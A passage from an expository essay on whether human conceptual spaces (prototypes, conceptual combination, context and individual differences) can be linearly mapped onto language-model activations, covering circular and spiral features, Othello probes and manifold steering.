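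How people classify things that fall between two prototypes depends on the kind of category. In *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, Hampton and colleagues (2009) gave people descriptions of things that combined features of two categories. As a building lost features of a church and gained those of an art gallery, the share of people who called it a church fell steadily, and the shares for "church" and "art gallery" added up to about 100%. But people hesitated to place an animal with features of two species in either one. A single probe trained to separate two species cannot represent this reluctance, because its two probabilities always add up to 100%, but a separate probe for each species can, because both may give low scores.

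### Pet fish and other combinations

In fuzzy set theory, membership comes in degrees, and the degree to which something is both A and B is the smaller of its degrees for A and for B. In 1981, the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected that a guppy is an atypical pet and an atypical fish but a very typical pet fish. If a guppy scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, the rule gives it only 0.4 as a pet fish. Hampton and Jönsson (2012), in *Typicality and Compositionality*, note that later research did not find this effect for guppies but did find it for many other examples.

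Osherson and Smith concluded that typicality and membership need separate theories. People may find a guppy more typical of pet fish than of pets or of fish, but something should count as a pet fish only if it is both a pet and a fish. People's judgments of membership also break this rule, however. Hampton (2024) reports in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* that 54% of participants agreed that a lift is a vehicle, while 82% of another group agreed that it is "a machine that is also a vehicle". This is called overextension, because people include things in the combination that they exclude from one of its parts.

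Negation and "or" cause similar problems. In one study, 80% of participants called a desk lamp furniture, so at most 20% should have accepted it as a household appliance that is not furniture, but 74% of a different group did. Only 10% thought a mushroom was a vegetable and nobody thought it was a fruit, but 50% agreed that it was either a fruit or a vegetable. Where different people answered the two questions, each person may have been consistent, but two comparable groups that followed logic would not produce such percentages.

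People also do not always treat category membership as transitive. In Hampton (1982), *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, students agreed that chairs are furniture and that a car seat is a chair, but denied that a car seat is furniture. The first experiment tested 20 students on 80 objects and five kinds of thing, such as beds and lamps. Among the cases in which a student accepted the kind as furniture, 22% followed this pattern. A second experiment, with 22 students and eight general categories, found 21.2%. Because Hampton chose the objects so that about a quarter of them would produce the pattern, these figures show that it exists but not how common it is. Ambiguous words explain some of the cases, since a rocky ledge may be a "shelf" only in another sense. Hampton estimated that ambiguity could account for no more than half of the less clear-cut cases. Seeing the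 counterexamples did not make students less confident that chairs are furniture.

Students apparently took "chairs are furniture" to mean that typical chairs are furniture, which a geometric model can easily represent. If "chair" covers the points from 4 to 8 on a line, with its prototype at 6, and "furniture" covers those from 5 to 12, then the prototypical chair is furniture, but a car seat at 4.5 is a chair and not furniture. Linear probes could also reproduce this pattern, as long as we don't assume that everything above the cutoff for "chair" is also above the cutoff for "furniture".

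### Adding two concept directions

If two concept directions are added, an activation's projection onto the sum is the sum of its projections onto each, so a high score on one concept can make up for a low score on the other. Hampton and Jönsson describe a similar trade-off. An apple that is very red but not quite ripe can resemble a typical red ripe apple closely enough for people to call it one, even though they would not call it ripe.

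They also give an example with features. Category A has three characteristic features, and anything with at least two of them belongs to it. B has three other features and the same rule. An item with all three features of A and one of B is represented as (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Its projection onto the vector for A, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), is 3, and its projection onto the vector for B, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), is 1, so it belongs to A but not to B. Adding the two vectors gives the item a score of 4, and adding the two cutoffs of 2 gives a cutoff of 4. Addition therefore produces overextension, because the item belongs to the combination without belonging to B.

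We can test whether addition also produces the right percentages by converting them into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which probes usually add up evidence. The 54% for "vehicle" becomes 0.16. If 80% of people would call a lift a machine, that becomes 1.39. The sum is 1.55, which converts back to 82%, the figure Hampton reports. For the desk lamp, subtracting the furniture score from the household appliance score gives the observed 74% if 92% of people would call it a household appliance. Both assumed percentages are plausible, but they were chosen to match the reported figures, so the calculation shows only that addition is compatible with these two results.

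Adding log-odds gives the wrong result for the mushroom. Even if 1% of people called it a fruit, the log-odds would be −4.60 for "fruit" and −2.20 for "vegetable", and their sum would predict that about 0.1% of people accept it as one or the other, when 50% actually did. A lower cutoff for "or" could fix this one case. But in two experiments on such combinations, Hampton needed negative interaction terms, which a plain sum lacks, to predict typicality. The more typical an item was of one category, the less its typicality in the other added.

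Another example from Osherson and Smith rules out a much wider class of rules, those that use only the scores for the two parts. A figure halfway between a circle and a square is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better "round square" than a "round circle". Any rule in this class, whether it adds, averages, multiplies or takes the smaller score, gives the two phrases equal results, because it combines the same score for "round" with equal scores for "circle" and "square".

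### Composite prototypes

Hampton's solution is that people first merge the features of the two concepts' prototypes into a composite prototype, then judge an item by its similarity to the composite.

A very simple version, which takes the midpoint of the two prototypes, already passes Osherson and Smith's test. Place "square" at 0 on a line and both "circle" and "round" at 1. The midpoint of "round" and "circle" is 1, and that of "round" and "square" is 0.5. The figure at 0.5 is then a perfect round square but only a moderately good round circle. In general, if m is the midpoint of prototypes p and q,

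|x − m|² = ½|x − p|² + ½|x − q|² − ¼|p − q|²

Any rule that uses only an item's distances to p and q lacks the last term, which depends on the distance between the two prototypes. This term allows something between a typical pet and a typical fish to be closer to the composite than to either prototype. Linear maps preserve midpoints, so a map that worked for the two prototypes would also work for this composite.

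However, combined concepts are rarely midpoints between their parts. Typical pets are cuddly and typical fish are not, but people imagine a pet fish as not cuddly at all, rather than half cuddly. They also drop typical fish attributes such as living in the ocean and being eaten. For "blue apple", Edward Smith and colleagues proposed that people replace the apple's usual colour with blue, leave its other attributes unchanged and give colour more weight when judging typicality, as Jönsson and Hampton (2012) explain. Averaging would instead produce a colour between blue and red.

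Which attributes people keep, drop or replace depends on what they know about pets, fish and apples. Hampton and Jönsson accept that the content of a combined concept therefore depends on general knowledge, as well as on its parts and how they combine. This means no fixed operation on two vectors can be right for every combination. Analysts cannot rely on adding two directions to get one for "pet fish", but they can still record the model's activations for pet fish and fit a probe to those.

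### Concepts embedded in theories

In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin proposed an account that gives general knowledge a larger role. In their view, people often classify a thing by asking which category best explains its features, much as a doctor looks for the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. Similarity to a prototype may determine how typical a thing is of its category without determining which category it belongs to.

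In a story by Rips, a birdlike creature comes to look like an insect. When hazardous chemicals caused the change, participants judged the creature to be more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal stage of life, they judged the early, birdlike form to be more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. The cause of the change affected how participants categorised the creature, independently of its appearance. Hampton criticises the experiment because the same participants answered all the questions together, which may have encouraged them to give different answers, and because they could not say that the creature had changed category. His own results are less favourable to Murphy and Medin. When he described the offspring of two zebras, which looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet, only a third of participants said it was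 really a zebra.

A defender of prototypes can include hidden features such as parentage and internal organs, as Hampton does. In a vector space, each would be another coordinate. But people also know how features depend on one another, for example that birds need wings to fly. Coordinates for "has wings" and "flies" do not represent that dependence. An analyst could add a coordinate for it, but a theory would still have to determine how much each coordinate matters in a particular case, and a space with one fixed distance rule does not let those weights vary. The objection therefore counts mainly against the whole-space claim. If a model has classified the creature as a bird, a linear probe may detect that classification, however the model reached it. Theories do not explain everything about human categories either, since a causal explanation of what furniture is would not obviously explain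 why people waver over bookends.

Hampton now thinks that concepts serve too many purposes to have a common structure. Some group things by resemblance, others by scientific theory or explicit rule. Under the English law he describes, a defendant is guilty of receiving stolen goods only if the defendant possessed the goods, the goods had already been stolen, and the defendant knew this. Some cases of this crime are more typical than others, but all three conditions are necessary. If a jury added up scores for the three, overwhelming proof of the first two could make up for a lack of evidence about the third, and the jury would convict people who had bought stolen goods in good faith.

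## How context and individual differences change the space

A map of human concepts usually comes from one task that one group of people did once. The whole-space claim requires the same map to hold in other situations and for each person in the group. There is good evidence that it does not, although one of the best-known experiments is weaker than it first seemed. Many of the differences between situations or people stretch the space along its axes, which a linear map can reproduce.

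### How much context matters

Tversky thought that the similarity of two things depends on what else people are comparing. In one experiment, he showed 50 people a neutral face and asked which of three other faces was most like it. Two of the options, one frowning and one smiling, were the same for everyone. The third was a second smiling face for one group and a second frowning face for the other. The group with two smiling faces chose the shared frowning face more often, by 32 percentage points. Tversky's explanation, the diagnosticity principle, was that people mentally sort the faces into groups. Two smiling faces make smiling the obvious basis for sorting, so the neutral face and the frowning one end up together and seem more alike. He and Gati found shifts of about 12 points when they used countries instead of faces.

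But these choices could shift even if nobody changed their judgment of how similar any two faces are. Suppose half of all people find neutral faces more like frowning ones, and the other half find them more like smiling ones. A single frowning face then gets 50% of the choices. If a second frowning face is added, the two split that 50%, so the original one gets only about 25%.

To rule this out, Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both experiments with four samples of about 200 to 250 people and also asked everyone to rank all three options. The ranking shows whether people place the original frowning face above the original smiling one, regardless of the third face. The choices shifted as Tversky had found, though by less, with a standardised effect of 0.23. The effect in the rankings was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only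 one sample, Americans who judged the faces online, showed a clear shift in the rankings, of 17.5 points. Dutch students who judged the same faces did not. These results leave little evidence of the effect for countries and mixed evidence for faces.

Context has clearer effects when it changes people's purpose. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied categories that people make up to achieve a goal, such as things to take from a burning house. Children, dogs, stereos and blankets have little else in common. Yet people agree about which members are better examples about as well as they do for common categories such as fruit and furniture. The average correlation between two people's typicality ratings was 0.56 for nine made-up categories and 0.50 for nine common ones. People can evidently work out a typicality ranking without having stored the category in memory. In a space arranged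 by general resemblance, the things worth saving from a fire would be scattered, although a single direction for "a serious loss if it burned" might still pick them out.

*Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988) describes two other studies of this kind. In one, American students rated typicality from the point of view of, for example, a business person or a hippie. Students who took the same point of view agreed with one another, but those who took different points of view agreed little. In the other, people read about a secretary who enjoyed a beverage during her morning break, or a truck driver who enjoyed one with his doughnut. Coffee was the best example of a beverage in both stories. People preferred tea to milk as the secretary's drink, and milk to tea as the truck driver's.

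Medin and Shoben's own experiment showed that the similarity of two adjectives depends on the noun. They gave 46 students 16 sets of three adjectives, each combined with one of three nouns, and asked which two of the resulting phrases were most alike. For shoes, 88% chose black and blue. For eyes, 87% chose blue and green. The results for white, grey and black also varied:

| Noun | White and grey most similar | Grey and black most similar |
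|---|---|---|
| Hair | 73% | 27% |
| Cloud | 43% | 57% |
| Bear | 23% | 77% |

Medin and Shoben suggest that ageing links white hair with grey hair, and that storms link grey clouds with black ones. Each percentage comes from only about 15 people, and the majority for clouds was apparently 8 out of 14, so this example is weak evidence on its own. But the effect of the noun was highly reliable across all 16 sets.

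### Stretching the axes

The standard geometric reply is that the items stay where they are, but people pay more attention to some dimensions than to others. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky expresses this with a weight for each dimension. The distance between items i and j is

d(i, j) = (Σ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|ʳ)^(1/r)

where xᵢₘ is the position of item i on dimension m, and wₘ is the attention that this dimension receives. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. As before, r is 1 for city-block distance and 2 for Euclidean distance.

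If three items lie at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 3) and C = (3, 1), and r = 2, the squared distance from A is w₁ + 9w₂ for B and 9w₁ + w₂ for C.

| Weight on dimension 1 | Weight on dimension 2 | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.72 | 1.61 |

Under equal weights, B and C are equally far from A. If people attend more to one dimension, whichever of B and C differs less from A on that dimension becomes the nearer one. If A is coffee, B is tea and C is milk, the second row fits the secretary and the third fits the truck driver.

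Reweighting is linear. With r = 2, it multiplies each coordinate by the square root of its weight, so in the second row it multiplies the first coordinate by 0.89 and the second by 0.45. If a linear map takes a model's activations to the original points, the same map followed by this reweighting is also linear. Each context can therefore have its own linear map. But a single map can work for both the secretary and the truck driver only if the model's activations for the three drinks change with the context in the same way as people's judgments. Otherwise, the map would have to put tea both nearer to coffee than milk is and farther away.

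An analyst could also keep one map for the coordinates and change only the weights. This is weaker than the whole-space claim, but it still assumes a lot of common structure and requires the right axes. Suppose the analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, which leaves all unweighted Euclidean distances unchanged. A stays at (0, 0), B moves to (2.83, 1.41) and C to (2.83, −1.41). On each axis, B is now as far from A as C is, so B and C remain equally far from A whatever the weights. So a map that fits people's judgments perfectly in one context may be impossible to adapt to another by reweighting.

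Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, tested this idea with 16 semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. He derived a map of the shapes from the errors people made in identifying them. Other groups then learned to sort the same shapes into two categories, by size, by angle or by a combination of both. Nosofsky kept the map and estimated only three numbers for each sorting task: an attention weight, an overall sensitivity to differences and a bias towards one category. The model accurately predicted how people sorted the shapes in all four tasks, but only when the attention weights could change between tasks. Nosofsky excluded people who performed poorly, which left fewer than two-thirds of the 308 participants in the analysis. The study is still good evidence that one space can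 serve several purposes, at least for simple shapes with two obvious dimensions.

*Inverse MDS* (Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2012) extends the reply to similarity judgments in general, where the weights may depend on the task, the other items and even the order of presentation. With so much freedom, the weights can fit many results without explaining them. For example, Medin and Shoben asked people to rate how good a banana a straight banana is, and how good a boomerang a straight boomerang is, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 3.8 for the banana and 1.1 for the boomerang. Rarity does not explain the difference, because almost everyone in a separate group estimated that at most 1 in 100 bananas is straight, and gave the same estimate for boomerangs. A larger weight on shape for boomerangs would fit the ratings, but the reason for that weight, presumably that a boomerang needs its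 curve to fly properly, comes from knowledge about boomerangs and not from the space.

### Changes that stretching cannot produce

Different weights on hue and lightness could explain why blue goes with black for shoes and with green for eyes, but not why grey is closer to white in one context and to black in another, if all three lie on one line from light to dark. If white is at 0, grey at 4 and black at 10, a weight multiplies both gaps by the same factor, so grey stays closer to white however much attention people give to lightness. No other linear map can reverse the order either, because linear maps preserve the ratios of lengths along a line. Adding dimensions such as age for hair and storminess for clouds could explain the reversal, but Medin and Shoben object that a model that allows new dimensions whenever they are needed no longer rules anything out.

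How much this matters depends on what the points stand for. If an analyst represents "white hair" by adding a fixed vector for "white" to one for "hair", then

(hair + grey) − (hair + white) = grey − white = (cloud + grey) − (cloud + white)

The steps from white to grey and from grey to black must then each be the same for hair and clouds. People's judgments suggest that the steps differ between the two, which is a problem for the relation claim. If the analyst instead records a separate activation for each whole phrase, white hair and white clouds are different points, and a linear map may be able to place all six phrases as people do.

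Typicality can also depend on combinations of attributes. In another of Medin and Shoben's experiments, average typicality ratings were 7.4 for small metal spoons, 7.1 for large wooden ones, 4.7 for large metal ones and 2.4 for small wooden ones. If size and material contributed separately to the distance from a single prototype, whichever material made small spoons more typical would also make large spoons more typical, whatever the weights. This prediction failed for 19 of 20 nouns. The ratings are evidence against a single prototype rather than against the space, because an exemplar account like Nosofsky's can explain them without moving any points. People remember many large wooden spoons and small metal ones but hardly any small wooden ones.

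Weights are also limited because they act on the whole space at once. Nosofsky (1988) noted that stretching the space to separate one item from its neighbours also changes the distances between those neighbours and the remaining items. Attention to a single item, such as one face in a crowd, may need a local change that no weighting of the axes can provide.

### Differences between people

Most of these results are group averages, and individuals agree with each other much less than group averages do. Barsalou (1987), in *The instability of graded structure*, found that two people's typicality judgments usually correlate at about 0.5. Rosch and Armstrong et al. had reported correlations of about 0.9, but these were between group averages.

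Both figures can be right. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the average ratings of two groups of n people should correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5 and ten people in each group, the formula gives 5 / 5.5 = 0.91. Grand and colleagues found similarly high agreement for properties such as size and danger, where the average ratings from two halves of about 12 raters each typically correlated at 0.94. The formula predicts that correlation even if two individual raters would correlate at only about 0.57.

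People might disagree because they answer carelessly or because their concepts differ. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, distinguished these possibilities by asking every question twice. They assigned each of 1,799 people in the United States one animal or politician, such as a finch, and asked them 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not answering at random.

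The researchers then grouped people whose answers were alike. Their statistical model allowed for inconsistency in people's answers and added a new group only if this improved the explanation enough. They found between 5 and 13 variants of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician. Marti and colleagues then applied a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants of common nouns exist in the population. The chance that two random people share a variant was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

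Marti and colleagues' figure for average agreement between people, 50% with a range from 33% to 62%, is less convincing. They take it to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But with only two possible answers, random pairs agree about half the time when the group is evenly split, and more often otherwise. A concept could not score 33% on a simple measure of agreement, so the 50% must measure something else and is not comparable with the 88%.

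The variants are patterns of answers, so people with different variants may still call the same birds finches. Some variants could arise because people give different weights to the dimensions of a common space, which stretches it differently for each person. Someone who attends to ancestry will judge a penguin to be more like a chicken than like a whale, while someone who attends to swimming may judge the opposite. Scaling methods available since 1970 place the items in one space for everyone and give each person separate weights. Marti and colleagues grouped the answers without assuming any space, so we can't tell from their results how many variants such weights could explain.

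In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and their answers showed similar numbers of variants. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. They may have had different ideas of seals or of grace. Either way, the result is a problem for the readout claim, because the labels used to train a probe for "graceful" depend on who provides them.

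People also tend not to notice such disagreement. Participants guessed that about two-thirds of others would give the same answer as they did, and their guesses were nearly the same whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. A researcher who labels a probe's training examples without help from others is likely to make the same mistake.

### Differences between languages and cultures

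Languages divide the world very differently. English uses "in" for containment and "on" for support, whereas Korean has one verb, *kkita*, for things that fit tightly together, whether one contains the other or is attached to it. But speakers who use different words may still share the same space. In *Where are the Concepts?*, Malt, Gennari and colleagues review experiments in which speakers of three languages named household containers in distinctly different ways, yet gave very similar judgments of how alike the containers were. Other researchers found much the same with French and Dutch speakers in Belgium, and with speakers of 17 languages who sorted colours. A linear map might therefore reproduce the similarities for all these speakers, with different boundaries for each language's words.

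This is encouraging for concepts of things people can perceive, such as bottles and colours, but it may not extend to abstract concepts such as honesty. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023) report in *Consensus Paper* that abstract concepts vary more between people and between cultures than concrete ones do.

Drawings suggest more variation even for concrete things. In *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches from 236 countries and territories. The sketches came from an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw one of 344 things while a neural network tries to guess it. The researchers used DINOv2 to turn the sketches into vectors, then looked for clusters among the drawings of each concept and found a median of two. Drawings of pizza, for example, split into slices and whole pizzas.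 For each concept, they also ranked all the others by the similarity of the drawings and by the similarity of the words in an embedding. The average agreement between the two rankings was only 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then compared countries by how often their players drew each version of a thing. The resulting similarities matched cultural distances from the World Values Survey 32% better than word-based similarities did.

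The cultural comparison favours the drawings because the word measure assigns each country the vectors of its main language, so it cannot distinguish Australia from the United States. The clusters are also a poor guide to how many concepts people have. Drawings of fish split into those facing left and those facing right, but the people who drew them probably don't differ in what they think a fish is. Drawings of pizza slices were closest to drawings of triangles, while whole pizzas ranked 284th. These distances measure visual similarity in DINOv2's representations, and few people would say that a slice of pizza is more like a triangle than like a pizza. The data also include only drawings that the network recognised, which probably excluded some of the more unusual ones.

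### The average person

A defender of a shared human space can reply that individual differences don't matter much if the average is stable. The average is stable with enough raters, and it is often what an analyst wants, for instance when checking whether a model ranks animals by danger roughly as most people do. Kabbach and Herbelot add in *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) that people can disagree on particular similarity judgments and still have spaces with the same underlying structure.

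Researchers tested how agreement on word pairs relates to agreement between whole spaces by building word vectors from different collections of text, as stand-ins for people with different experiences. Choosing dimensions that better matched human similarity ratings did not reliably bring the whole spaces closer together. Agreement or disagreement on a list of word pairs is therefore weak evidence of whether two spaces match.

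Averaging across people can also produce a space that no individual has. Suppose half of a group compares items A, B and C from the earlier example only on the first dimension, and the other half compares them only on the second.

| | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use dimension 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| People who use dimension 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Everyone in this group arranges the items along a line, with one of B and C much closer to A than the other. The average is an equilateral triangle, which needs two dimensions and puts B and C at the same distance from A. A linear map from a model's activations could reproduce this triangle perfectly without matching any person's arrangement. Marti and colleagues cite a 1963 warning by the psychologists Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick that the "average person" may not resemble any actual participant.

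The extra dimension in this example reflects something real, because both halves of the group fit into the same plane once each has its own weights. But the averages would be the same if everybody found all three items equally different. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to keep each person's judgments separate and test whether one set of axes, weighted differently for each person, predicts new judgments by the same people.

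## Curved and circular features inside models

Even if everyone shared one stable space of concepts, a linear map from a model's activations to that space would work only if the activations were arranged in a compatible way. The linear representation hypothesis is the usual reason to expect this, but researchers have found features that form circles, spirals and nested layers instead of single directions. Some of these features are an obstacle to a linear explanation, while others only require the map to use several directions together.

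### The strong and weak hypotheses

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that models represent all features as directions, so one counterexample refutes it. The weak version is that models represent some features this way. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that nothing can refute this version, because a defender can always say that the counterexample was not one of the features they meant. Even so, 447 new papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and much of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify probing or steering.

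Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should specify one model, layer, feature and dataset. By their definition, the feature is linearly represented if a linear map plus a shift predicts it from that layer's activations, on that dataset, with an average error below a stated limit.

These details matter because results do not transfer reliably. Mathematical arguments that training favours linear structure cover only a model's last layer, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, for unknown reasons. Studies can also use the same word for different features. One study of gender compared pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences about nurses. A linear result for one of these features is little evidence about the other, and neither result justifies a probe for honesty in a newer model.

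### Storing a feature and reading it

"Linear" can describe how a model stores a feature or how an analyst reads it, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate the two in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Features have a linear representation if the activation is a sum of one vector per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. They have linear accessibility if a linear probe can recover each strength from the activation.

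Suppose a layer with two numbers stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with a strength of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "happy" then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the "cat" vector gives 2.6, which is too high because the "happy" vector adds 0.6 in that direction. The probe (1, −0.75) gives the correct 2 for "cat", and (0, 1.25) gives the correct 1 for "happy". So the best probe for a concept need not point in the direction the model uses to store it. The two storage vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and the two probes have a cosine of −0.6, so an analyst who used these angles to judge whether the concepts are related would reach opposite conclusions depending on which pair they compared.

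Perfect probes like these are impossible when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how many neurons it takes to store m features if at most k are active at once. About k × log(m/k) are enough if any decoding method is allowed, while linear probes need roughly k² times a logarithm of the number of features. Doubling k therefore about doubles the number of neurons needed if any method is allowed, and about quadruples it for linear probes. Linear probes need more neurons because each active feature adds a small error to the reading of every other, and these errors can add up instead of cancelling. A nonlinear decoder can use the fact that few features are active to identify them.

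Under both results, a layer can store far more features than it has neurons, which supports the general idea behind linear methods. But a model may store a concept as a direction that no linear probe can read accurately, so a probe's failure does not rule out that the concept is represented linearly.

### Circles, spirals and layers

This framework still gives each feature one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one. Their definition excludes multi-dimensional features that split into independent parts, such as a location's latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds.

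Engels and colleagues sorted the directions that sparse autoencoders had found in the language model GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by similarity, then examined the activations that each cluster reconstructed. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a measure of how hard a feature is to split. The researchers could not interpret many of the other high-ranking clusters, so it remains unclear how common such features are.

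The researchers also tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly and 29 of 49 about weekdays. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a well-ordered circle without being able to calculate with it.

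A model with a circular representation may not calculate by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because moving the point on the circle changes which month goes into the sum, however the model adds.

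Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the activations for a number a with a linear combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair describes a circle that the numbers go around once every T steps. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 93 share a position because they have the same last digit, but the term a separates them. Together the terms describe a kind of spiral. Replacing real activations in the language model GPT-J with the fitted values restored most of the model's support for the correct sum, with a score of 7.21 compared with 8.34 for the real activations. A fit using powers of a scored only 3.09. In division and multiplication, a general-purpose fit of the same size did better than the spiral, so number representations probably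 contain further structure.

A linear map can still recover a number's size from the spiral, since the number itself, a, is one of the spiral's terms. But raw distances between activations also depend on last digits, so an analyst who wants distances to represent size alone has to choose a map that discards the circles.

The clearest counterexample to the strong hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol at a scale set by its position in the sequence, in layers like those of an onion. This is similar to storing 3 and 7 as the single number 37. No linear function of that number can recover its last digit, because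 the digit runs from 0 to 9 and starts again as the number grows.

In networks with 48 or 64 units, editing a separate linear subspace for each position never successfully swapped symbols, while edits based on scale produced the right output 83% and 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 units, the linear edits always worked. These results refute the strong hypothesis, but they also suggest that networks may use scale to store information mainly when their capacity is limited, which makes this less of a concern for large language models.

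### Seven days on a heptagon

Linear probes can also succeed when a concept is laid out in a circle rather than along a line. For example, the seven days of the week can be spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and projected onto two arrows from its centre.

| Day | Arrow towards Monday | Arrow midway between Saturday and Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | −0.62 |
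| Wednesday | −0.22 | −1.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | −0.62 |
| Friday | −0.90 | 0.22 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | 0.90 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0.90 |

With a cutoff of 0.8, the arrow towards Monday separates Monday from every other day, and by symmetry each day has an arrow that does the same. With a cutoff of 0.5, the other arrow separates the weekend from the working week. But no straight line separates Tuesday and Thursday from the rest, because the segment from Tuesday to Thursday crosses the segment from Wednesday to Sunday. If a line had Tuesday and Thursday on one side and Wednesday and Sunday on the other, the crossing point would have to be on both sides at once, which is impossible.

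If an analyst trained eight linear probes, one for each day of the week and one for the weekend, all eight would succeed. This would rule out a straight line from Monday to Sunday, on which a single cutoff can isolate only the first or last day, but it would not distinguish a circle from seven unrelated directions. A probe for "Tuesday or Thursday" would fail on a perfectly flat circle, but it might still succeed on real activations, which have thousands of dimensions and are never perfectly flat.

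The circle matters most at midpoints. The straight midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, while the path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday at the full radius. If an analyst steers a model from Monday to Thursday by adding a vector, the activation passes close to the centre, where it resembles no particular day.

### How the choice of concept decided the Othello case

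Crossing lines also explain a well-known dispute about Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network, similar to a language model, that learned to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves without being given the board. A nonlinear probe could recover the state of the board from the activations, but linear probes did poorly, which made the representation look nonlinear.

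*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared linear probes that differed only in their labels. Probes that classified each board square as black, white or empty were right 62% to 75% of the time, depending on the layer. Always guessing the most common state would be right 62% of the time. Probes that classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99% accuracy by the middle of the network.

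The labels can make this difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Two numbers can represent these facts. The first is 1 if the disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it is "yours". The second is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Black discs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. Colour is the product of the two numbers, and a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum of them.

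The network also uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. When Nanda and colleagues added a vector to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves on the altered board fell from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier, more complicated nonlinear method achieved 0.12. Late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read, so it presumably also has other ways of finding them.

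The representation was therefore nonlinear for "black" but linear for "mine". Most people would describe the board by colour, and an analyst who did the same would have missed the linear structure. But if analysts may redefine a concept until some probe succeeds, the weak hypothesis becomes even harder to refute. It would help if they chose the human concept in advance and reported when probes for it failed, even if a related concept worked.

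### Measuring and steering along the curve

The relation claim is about distances, whereas probes test whether an analyst can separate things. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared distances in activation space with distances between a model's outputs. Like Gärdenfors, they started from the idea that distance in a space of concepts represents dissimilarity. They also cited evidence that people who get the day of the week wrong usually name a neighbouring day.

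Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. This curve is a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which the values of a feature are arranged.

They drew a second curve from the outputs in the same way. The model's answer to each question is a set of probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The researchers averaged these probabilities for each answer and took their square roots, so that the ordinary distance between two points matches a standard measure of the difference between two such sets, up to a constant factor. Both curves were closed loops for weekdays and months, and open for letters and ages.

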